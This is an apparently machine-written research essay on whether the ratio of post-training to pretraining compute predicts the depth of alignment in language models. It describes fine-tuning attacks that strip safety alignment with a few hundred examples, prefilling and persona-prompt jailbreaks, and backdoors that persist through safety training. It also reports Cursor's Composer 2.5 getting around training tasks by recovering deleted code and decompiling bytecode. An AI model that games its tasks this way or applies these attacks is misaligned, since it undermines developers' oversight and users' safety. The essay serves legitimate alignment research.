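# Does the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute predict how deep alignment goes?

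## What the compute ratio is and what "deep" alignment means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on trillions of tokens of text, then post-train it, usually on far less material, to behave as they want. Alignment is the part of that work meant to make the model act on intended values, for example by refusing to help with a bombing or admitting that it cannot verify a citation. For years, post-training took only a small fraction of the compute (the arithmetic that training requires). Many people concluded that alignment must therefore be a thin layer over whatever pretraining produced, and that it should be easy to remove.

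The popular version of this idea is a cartoon of a language model as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, reproduces a drawing from February 2023 in which the monster's body is labeled as pretraining. Post-training adds a small human face and a smiley on a stick, the latter marked "cherry on top". *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) makes the same case, calling post-training alignment "fundamentally shallow" and pointing out that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can undo it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. It considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's overall alignment and thinks post-training matters much more. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from loose terms, since "little post-training" and "shallow" can each mean several things.

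### The training stages

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and continues almost any text in the same vein, including harmful text. The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually complete public account of how six open models were developed, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

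Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but uses a smaller, selected dataset. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and places the stage between pretraining and post-training in order and size. The K2 developers midtrained their flagship on about 1.9 trillion tokens, including long documents, reasoning, code, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. They used the agent records in midtraining instead of saving them for post-training, so the boundary between the stages is partly a matter of choice.

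Post-training covers several methods with different objectives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the pretraining loss to example responses for the model to imitate. Preference training uses judgments of which response is better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the model for outputs that match people's preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward step and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores the model's own attempts at tasks with checkable answers, such as a proof or a program that must pass its tests. *Controllable AI* (2026) writes the reinforcement learning objective as maximising E[R(x)], the expected reward R over outputs x that the model produces. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate text from another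 source, while reinforcement learning acts on outputs the model already produces at least some of the time.

Post-training includes training for task success as well as alignment. Most of the post-training for the K2 developers' flagship model was for task success. They trained separate experts in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention, merged them into one model, and finished with SFT.

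### Compute ratio, data ratio and alignment share

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the 6. Running a token through the model takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, bringing the total to 6. The formula ignores attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12% to 20% higher for three Llama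 2 models, but an error of that size hardly matters when the quantities in dispute differ a thousandfold.

Mixture-of-experts models route each token through only some of their parameters, so N must count only the active ones. The K2 flagship has about 376 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables but uses 23.6 billion per token, so the formula gives roughly 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for its pretraining. Using the full parameter count would make this estimate sixteen times too large.

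Reinforcement learning compute has to be counted separately, because the model must generate attempts before it can learn from them. Generation takes about 2N FLOPs per token, and training on the result takes 6N. *Divergent Paths* (2026) applied these rates to an 8-billion-parameter agent and found that generating attempts took 89% of the compute and updating the model took 11%, so the model processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token it trained on. Part of the gap comes from the training method, which compares 16 attempts at a task and discards the group if they all earn the same reward. A large amount of reinforcement learning compute is therefore weak evidence that the model changed much.

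The **compute ratio** is a model's post-training compute divided by its pretraining compute. Midtraining counts as neither, so a developer could change the ratio by reclassifying it. For example, counting the K2 flagship's midtraining as post-training would raise its ratio by about 0.13.

The **data ratio** compares dataset sizes instead of compute. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as k, the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. In the paper's theory, k governs how quickly further training erodes alignment. Unlike the compute ratio, k has pretraining in the numerator, so k is large when alignment data is scarce.

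The **alignment share** is the fraction of post-training compute whose training signal rewards intended values or conduct rather than task success. The topic of the data alone does not determine this share. In an experiment at OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). The model beat a baseline with the same compute on 44 of 53 alignment-related tests from outside the training set. They then trained another model on the same conversations, with the same compute, but rewarded generic helpfulness, and found no significant gain on any of the ten tests they used for the comparison. The conversations counted toward the alignment share only in the first run, because only that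 run rewarded intended values or conduct in them.

A hypothetical model shows how much the three quantities can differ. Suppose a developer pretrains a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. The developer then fine-tunes it once on 500 million tokens of well-behaved responses, using 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and releases it. Later the developer trains the same model further with RLVR on mathematics and code. Generating 10 trillion tokens of attempts and training on 1 trillion of them takes another 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs.

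| | Alignment training only | Same alignment training, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 0.00005 | 0.43 |
| Data ratio (k) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Alignment share | 100% | about 0.01% |

The compute ratio has grown more than 8,000-fold with no new alignment data. A long stretch of training on other things could weaken the model's values as easily as strengthen them, so the second version's much higher ratio need not mean much deeper alignment. In both columns, the compute ratio multiplied by the alignment share equals 1/k. This holds only because training uses each alignment token once, at the usual 6N FLOPs per token. It fails if a developer repeats the data or does the alignment by reinforcement learning.

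### Four senses of depth

Depth of alignment is how well aligned behaviour survives later training, adversarial prompts and unfamiliar situations. Researchers also use "depth" to mean how far a change reaches into a response or a network. These properties are distinct, and researchers test them separately.

**Removal cost** is the amount of further fine-tuning, in examples, steps or tokens, needed to raise unsafe behaviour to a stated level. That level is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 such requests, had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and counted only the 5s as successful attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, on 100 harmful requests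 paired with harmful answers. The ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each step used 64 examples, so the ASR passed 80% after the model had processed fewer than 400 examples, counting repeats.

A removal cost depends on the fine-tuning procedure as well as the model. When Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with a loss function that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of a response, the ASR ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers could impose such a loss, but someone who has downloaded the model would have no reason to use it. Removal costs from different experiments are comparable only if the data, training settings and target ASR are similar.

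**Persistence under adversarial prompts** is how well alignment holds up against attacks that don't change the model's parameters. Jagadeesh and colleagues opened health and mental health conversations with a persona prompt that steered the model toward bad medical guidance. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with alignment-focused training fell from 0.455 to 0.336. In another kind of attack, called prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer ("Sure, here's a detailed guide") and the model continues from there.

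**Generalisation to unfamiliar situations** means aligned behaviour in situations that alignment training didn't cover, with no attacker involved. In another run, Jagadeesh and colleagues confined the alignment data to health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On one of these, which tested whether the model would cheat on impossible coding tasks, the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

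**Reach** is about where in the response, or where in the network, alignment training makes a difference. To measure it along a response, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between aligned and base models, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's, at each token. Most of the difference sat in the first few tokens. A refusal can indeed work that way, because the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

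p(h | x) = p(first token | x) × p(rest of h | x, first token)

Training can drive the product to zero by reducing only the first factor, leaving the second at one. The opening matters a great deal even in base models. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% once the experimenters made its answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that SFT and DPO would settle on this shortcut because a base model tends to continue harmfully after a long enough harmful opening, and the alignment loss produces only weak updates at those late positions.

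The evidence on how much of the network alignment changes is more mixed. *Beyond Safe Data* cites findings that refusals depend on a small fraction of neurons and that a single direction in the model's internal activity can control them, which suggests that alignment may change only a small part of the network. But *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tried preference training on selected layers only and got substantial gains from the layers nearest the input and limited gains from those nearest the output. This suggests that alignment isn't just a change to the last layers, though training only selected layers can't show where ordinary training makes its changes.

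A model's alignment can be deep in one of these senses and shallow in another. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 "safety recovery" examples, in which a response starts out harmful and then breaks off into a refusal, along with harmless material to preserve its other abilities. This extended the effect of alignment much further into the response. The success rate of the prefilling attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens prefilled, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with forty. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the model, although the resulting attack success rate was lower than the original model's in several cases. The recovery examples train the model to refuse after a harmful start, but an attacker who can fine-tune the model changes the parameters that produce this behavior.

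Even within a single sense of "deep", alignment can be deeper for some behaviours than for others. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the model with alignment-focused training lost almost as much as the comparison model on HealthBench, a test of medical answers (0.31 against 0.35). But it lost only 0.08 on a broader misalignment test, where the comparison model lost 0.36. The researchers point out that the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the extra resilience may come from reinforcement learning in general.

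### What "predict" would require

The compute ratio predicts depth if someone who knew a new model's ratio could estimate, say, how hard its alignment would be to remove before attacking it. One fragile model with a small ratio isn't enough to show this. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a predictive relationship of this kind for a different question in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small chess models, of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, ran reinforcement learning on puzzles, and compared 36 combinations of the two stages. Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Over the range they tested, performance rose by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and that amount grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. They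 found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

Even that relation depends on the measure. Reinforcement learning kept raising the share of puzzles that models solved on a single try, but for the larger models it did little to raise the share they solved at least once in sixteen tries. Similarly, a compute ratio might predict how well alignment resists prompts but not how hard it is to remove.

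The equivalent claim about alignment would be an equation of the form depth = a + b × log(compute ratio), with one sense of depth fixed in advance and b clearly different from zero across many models. That would have to remain true after controlling for factors such as training method and model size. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly over the whole response as standard DPO did. Ji and colleagues report that larger models, and models with more pretraining data, fall back more readily toward their pretraining behaviour. The compute ratio would also have to predict depth better than alternatives such as k, the alignment share and the measured change in the model's outputs. A low ratio may not mean that the trained behaviour is easy to remove. Experimenters can implant hidden behaviours,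 called backdoors, by fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of pretraining compute, and *Beyond Safe Data* cites evidence that these persist through SFT, RLHF and adversarial training.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this standard. Published training budgets can show whether post-training compute is still small relative to pretraining, but not how deep alignment goes. Theory can supply a mechanism and, more usefully, a formula that experiments could contradict. Other studies measure how little post-training adds, often to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) summarises this hypothesis as the claim that post-training merely surfaces knowledge from pretraining. These studies are only indirect evidence about depth, because a small addition can still be hard to undo.

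Experiments that undo alignment measure directly how hard it is to remove, but they usually use finished models that differ from one another in many ways at once. Experiments that vary the amount of alignment training or pretraining while holding the rest fixed come closest to a direct test. Reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of RLVR, resemble the right-hand column of the table above. If depth followed total post-training compute, these models should be hard to misalign whatever share of that compute went to alignment.

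The timing of alignment data is separate from its amount. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put favourable text about AI into pretraining and found that the resulting models stayed better aligned than others after identical post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether such effects last in frontier models that go through heavy reasoning training. If the same data improved alignment more when used early than late, two models with equal compute ratios could differ in depth because their developers used that data at different times.

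## How much compute post-training uses, and what that compute changes

As recently as December 2024, a developer could use only about 0.2% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer documents, and 5,000 for post-training. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and for a few models post-training has used more compute than pretraining. The argument that alignment is shallow because post-training is small does not apply to those models. It is harder to establish how much the extra compute changes a model.

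### Reported ratios since 2024

The first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, barely raised the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies how AI training scales, put the total compute for training one at about 1.01 times that of its base model, a ratio of 0.01. This is an outsider's estimate, since OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, with a chart of performance against reinforcement learning compute that had no numbers on the compute axis. Its successor o3 used roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning, which on Ord's figures would bring the total to about 1.1 times the base model's compute.

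DeepSeek has published enough data to calculate a ratio for R1, the reasoning model it built on the V3 base model and released in January 2025. The supplement to its R1 paper in *Nature* lists 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data, and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total is 5.5% of V3's pretraining hours. R1's own run accounts for only 1.5%, but some of R1-Zero's outputs went into R1's training data, so it would be odd to leave out the earlier model's hours entirely.

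xAI went much further, if its own chart is a fair guide. Its launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed reinforcement learning compute about level with pretraining compute. Ord, writing that October, doubted that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached the same point, but thought they were probably not far off. DeepSeek was well short of it. Its report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), puts the post-training budget above 10% of the pretraining cost. The company presented this as a large commitment, and blamed the weakness of open models on hard tasks partly on too little post-training compute.

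The highest ratios come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. According to the agency Digital Applied, Cursor ran reinforcement learning 20 times further than before on the same pretrained model for Composer 1.5, in early 2026, and says post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was reinforcement learning, the first Composer had a ratio of at least about 0.05. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, says the later model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, a launch graphic attributes about 85% of the model's total compute to Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning. That would make the added compute 5.7 times the rest, although some of it was continued pretraining.

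Anthropic has disclosed a figure for total training compute, but not how that compute was split between pretraining and post-training. In December 2026 its chief science officer published the company's pretraining loss curve, which tracks how well its base models predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so the curve gives no information about post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same disclosure put most of the company's frontier models at no more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and many considerably lower, and that Anthropic has since clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, but that the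 largest could still have used more. A total of 10²⁶ FLOPs is compatible with almost any ratio of post-training to pretraining compute. At a ratio of 0.1, post-training would have used about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and at a ratio of 1 it would have used 5 × 10²⁵.

OpenAI and Google have not published a split for their flagship models either, so most of the available figures come from developers of open models and from a company that builds on those models.

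| Model | Date | Post-training relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.002 | GPU-hours |
| First reasoning models | 2024 | about 0.01 | Ord's estimate of cost |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.015 to 0.055 | GPU-hours, without and with R1-Zero and data creation |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 1 | Launch chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | above 0.1 | Company's statement about cost |
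| Composer 1.5 | Early 2026 | above 1 | Company's statement about compute |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | up to about 5.7 | Launch graphic, includes continued pretraining |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | undisclosed | Total of at most 10²⁶ FLOPs |

The rise is real, but the table mixes units and very different kinds of developer. Cursor's ratios are high partly because it built on Kimi K2.5, which it did not pretrain, and could put its budget into the later stages. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If pretraining takes most of the increase, Cursor's ratio will fall even while its reinforcement learning grows.

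### From GPU-hours to alignment compute

Developers pay for chips by the hour, but the compute ratio is about operations. The two are related by

operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Reinforcement learning has low utilisation because the model spends so much of the run generating text, which keeps the chips less busy than training does. To estimate the cost of recent Chinese models, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. Their article appeared in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

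Suppose a developer reports that reinforcement learning took 10% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 23% for pretraining and 10% for reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning performed only about 4% as many operations. That estimate falls to 1.4% with the low end of the reinforcement learning range and the high end of the pretraining range, and rises to 13% with the opposite ends. Denain and Wu's appendix gives a range of 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning, which would lower the central estimate to 1.4%.

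Numerical precision complicates the conversion further. Denain and Wu put an H800's speed at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit. If a developer pretrains in 8-bit and does its reinforcement learning in 16-bit, the 4% drops below 3%. It's unclear whether this correction should count, because an 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one.

Most of these operations have nothing to do with alignment. If the alignment share is 5%, the proportion of alignment data in OpenAI's experiment, then alignment training uses 5% of 4%, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. Using the original 10% as a measure of alignment would then give a figure about fifty times too high. The 5% is only an illustration. Developers rarely report the real share, and outsiders would find it hard to work out. DeepSeek, for example, merges reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment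 into a single reinforcement learning stage. It rewards reasoning and agent tasks by fixed rules, and grades general tasks with a model that applies a separate rubric to each prompt. A rubric may reward honesty, clear writing or both.

Training for task success can also teach behavior nobody intended. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 had learned to get around some of its training tasks. In one, the model had to restore a feature Cursor had deleted from a codebase. It found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool, worked out the file format, and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside company's interface. When such an attempt passes its tests, training rewards the workaround, and the attempt counts toward post-training compute.

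EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate of safety work's share of all its AI research and development compute for the week of 13 to 20 July. This figure doesn't measure the share of a model's training compute used for alignment, because most research and development compute doesn't go into released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over periods covering parts of 2024 and 2025. A company could also spend 6% of its research compute on safety evaluations and interpretability without adding any examples to a model's alignment training.

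### Distillation and midtraining

Even with a complete log of a developer's operations, it would be unclear which ones to count toward a particular model. To train V3.2, for example, DeepSeek first made separate specialist models from the same base, covering mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, and trained each with large-scale reinforcement learning. It then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model, a process called distillation, and finished with thousands of steps of mixed reinforcement learning.

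If training the specialists used S FLOPs, the final model's own post-training used F, and pretraining used P, the compute ratio could be either (S + F)/P or F/P. The first counts all the post-training compute the developer used to obtain the behaviour, while the second counts only the training that changed the released parameters. F/P is therefore the more natural choice for asking how much post-training altered this particular network, but it omits the specialists' training, even though the distilled data carries the results of that training.

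Discovering a behaviour can take far more compute than installing it through distillation, and only the installation changes the final model. DeepSeek found that models trained on data distilled from specialist models performed only marginally below the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap. So most of the improvement that a specialist reached through a long search could pass to another model by imitation. Developers can distil alignment in the same way, and V3.2's training data included alignment data from this process.

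Midtraining also makes the ratio harder to define, because it falls between pretraining and post-training. Before post-training V3.2, DeepSeek continued pretraining on 943.7 billion tokens, after a short warm-up on 2.1 billion. That is about 6% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain V3, which isn't negligible when post-training uses 10% as much compute as pretraining. The added training adapted the model to a form of attention that needs less compute because it selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token instead of using all of them. DeepSeek used the same text as in an earlier stage that extended the model's context, and benchmark results hardly changed. It used a great deal of compute to make the model more efficient while keeping its behavior the same.

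For Composer 2.5 the treatment of midtraining decides whether post-training was larger than pretraining at all. Let f be the unknown fraction of Cursor's added compute that went to continued pretraining. If continued pretraining counts as midtraining, and so as neither stage, the ratio is 5.7 × (1 − f), which stays above 1 unless f exceeds 82%. If it counts as pretraining, the ratio is

0.85 × (1 − f) / (0.15 + 0.85 × f)

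and falls below 1 once f passes 41%. There is a related problem with models that share a base. Nesov guesses that several recent Claude releases are later checkpoints of the same pretraining runs, and that one may have learned partly from a larger model. If so, a single pretraining run appears in the denominator for several models, each with its own post-training.

### How much information a reward carries

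Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning get very different amounts of guidance from the same compute. In RLVR the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a reward, and the reward often says only whether the attempt passed. If attempts succeed with probability p, the average information in that result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward carries the most information, 1 bit on average, when half of the attempts succeed. It carries 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because a failure that was 99% certain provides almost no information. The average is also 0.08 bits at a success rate of 99%. It depends only on the success rate, so at the same success rate, the reward for a million-token attempt carries no more information than the reward for a hundred-token attempt.

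Ord compared this with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. A trained model can already predict much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token supplies only about 3 bits for most of pretraining. Early reasoning models used more than 10,000 tokens per attempt at a competition mathematics problem, so each token supplied less than 0.0001 bits. On long agent tasks, an attempt may take a million tokens, and each token then supplies less than a millionth of a bit.

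For the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, generating an attempt of 10,000 tokens and then training on it takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and yields at most 1 bit. The same compute would cover about 13,000 tokens of pretraining, which would yield some 40,000 bits. At a success rate of 1%, the developer would need about twelve attempts to obtain one bit, so pretraining would yield about 500,000 times as many bits for the same compute. With groups of 16 attempts, as in *Divergent Paths*, all 16 would fail 85% of the time at that success rate, and training would discard the group without an update.

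Counting bits instead of compute can reverse which of two training stages looks larger. The hypothetical developer's RLVR stage generated 10 trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is a billion attempts, which supply at most a billion bits. The alignment stage's 500 million tokens of well-behaved responses would supply 1.5 billion bits at Ord's rate of 3 per token. That rate is probably too high here, because polished responses are easier to predict than web text. At 1 bit per token, they would supply half a billion. At either rate, the alignment total is within a factor of about two of RLVR's maximum, although RLVR used more than 8,000 times as much compute.

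Ord calls these figures ceilings. A model may not learn all the information available to it, and many of the bits in web text concern details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. A developer can also give more informative rewards. A grader that awards one of ten scores can convey up to 3.3 bits, and other techniques provide feedback on individual tokens. When Composer 2.5 made a localised mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point in the record and computed how the hint changed the model's token probabilities. Cursor then removed the hint and trained the model toward those probabilities. It used this method for communication style as well as coding, so training on conduct may provide much more information per token than the task rewards used alongside it.

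Another reason not to treat bits as a measure of depth is that they limit how precisely a reward can specify what the model should do, but not how far training moves the model. A single bit can determine whether a developer rewards refusal or compliance, and optimising hard for one or the other would produce very different models. Sampling noise can also change parameters without adding useful information.

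Ord suspects that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they train on but adds little elsewhere. He points to game-playing agents, for which training on one Atari game usually hindered learning another. If the same were true of conduct, alignment by reinforcement learning would be narrow even when it was hard to remove. However, training in the OpenAI experiment improved results on tests far outside the training set, which is evidence that such alignment need not be narrow.

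### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

*RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) is the most direct test of how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its starting point. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot control model on a pick-and-place task. For each task, they made many versions with supervised fine-tuning and many with reinforcement learning, varying the training settings, and then tested them all on unrelated abilities the original model had. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less of those abilities.

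To find out why, they trained a network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any digit of the correct parity as a right answer. An image of a 4, for example, could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They could therefore create training labels that were all correct but were nearer to or further from the answers the network already favored. Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned networks on the new task. A single curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning, explaining 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. SFT trained on the correct labels with the smallest possible KL divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that reinforcement learning protects old abilities because it finds solutions close to the starting model, and that SFT can do as well if someone supplies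 equally close examples.

A short calculation shows where this preference comes from. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. Many distributions of answers are always correct, and the one closest to the model is its own distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up by 1/p. Every remaining answer is 1/p times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the starting model is

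log₂(1/p)

bits. That is 1 bit if the model was right half of the time and 6.6 bits if it was right 1% of the time. Training that samples the model's own attempts and reinforces the correct ones pushes it toward this nearest solution. SFT on someone else's answers pushes it toward theirs, which may be answers the model would almost never have given. The minimum change depends on how often the model already succeeded, and no amount of wasted compute increases it.

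This is a tendency, not a hard limit. Shenfeld and colleagues used small models, short training runs and no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. DeepSeek ran thousands of steps on V3.2 with such a penalty, but found that a weak one, or none, could work better for mathematics. Over that many steps, small changes can add up to a large one. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured the loss of old abilities rather than the loss of aligned behaviour, and measured KL divergence only on the new task. A model might stay close to its starting point on mathematics problems while its answers to dangerous requests changed considerably.

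Reinforcement learning also appears to make small adjustments when measured by the number of parameters it changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten models before and after training with seven algorithms. Only 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed, whereas SFT changed most of them. When they repeated the training and updated only the parameters that reinforcement learning had changed, they recovered almost the same final model.

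Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store parameters in a 16-bit format with only about two or three significant decimal digits, so a change of less than a few tenths of a percent can vanish when the computer saves the number. Reinforcement learning makes many tiny changes, so a parameter that looks untouched may have changed too little to register. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes that do register were spread through nearly all layers. The update matrices also had nearly full rank, meaning that they could not be reduced to a few directions without losing something.

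Experiments that restrict training from the start show that reinforcement learning can improve a model by training very few parameters. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines froze the original parameters and trained small added matrices. For reinforcement learning on mathematics, even the smallest matrices, of rank 1, worked as well as training the whole model. They explained this with the same information argument. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 addition to an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store them.

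In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris and colleagues (2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training only 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. Models trained by SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. The result depends on what the model could already do, since 26 bytes can't store much knowledge of arithmetic. The size of the change also doesn't tell us how hard it would be to remove.

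### Why equal compute buys unequal change

The improvement from a given increase in reinforcement learning compute also varies, and developers care more about improvement than about how far a model moves. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times more compute when it answered raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

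Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer chains of reasoning productive. But it recommends caution about the figure of 10,000, which rests on slopes read from a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis. It adds that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, an improved method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the group-comparison method that DeepSeek uses, though at much smaller scales than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was such a small part of the total cost, and developers have probably improved their algorithms and training tasks since. If so, a FLOP of reinforcement learning accomplishes more in 2026 than it did in 2024, and ratios from the two years are not directly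 comparable.

The return also depends on the model that enters reinforcement learning. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues make this precise. The relation they found has the form

score ≈ a + (b + c × log₁₀ D) × log₁₀ R

where D is the number of pretraining tokens, R is the reinforcement learning compute, and a sets the overall level for a given pretrained model. The two kinds of compute multiply each other's effect, so dividing one by the other throws away information. Take two models of equal size and equal compute ratio, one of which has ten times the pretraining tokens and therefore ten times the reinforcement learning. The larger effort gets an additional tenfold step, and each of its steps is worth c more. Their identical ratios would give no hint of this.

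Shen and colleagues could fit such a law because they held the task, the model family and the training method constant. Under those conditions, compute can stand in for how much the model changes. If a developer runs the same alignment training for longer on the same base model, the extra compute will generally move the model further, with diminishing effect. Compute can't stand in for change across developers or years, because the amount of change also depends on utilisation, reward design, how often the model already behaved as intended, and whether the compute went into the released parameters or into a specialist model that wrote data for them. Measuring the KL divergence between the models before and after alignment training, on prompts where aligned conduct matters, would avoid most of these problems, but researchers would still need to test how well the change resists further training.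 The elasticity theorem, for instance, ties resistance to the amount of data, not to compute.

Two DeepSeek models show that the amount of post-training compute doesn't determine how much of it goes to alignment. Alongside V3.2, DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale, which it calls its high-compute variant and built for heavier reasoning. During Speciale's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek relaxed the penalty on long answers and used only reasoning data, with extra material for mathematical proofs. This left out the human alignment data that was part of V3.2's reinforcement learning mix. Speciale reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

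## Theories of why fine-tuning undoes alignment

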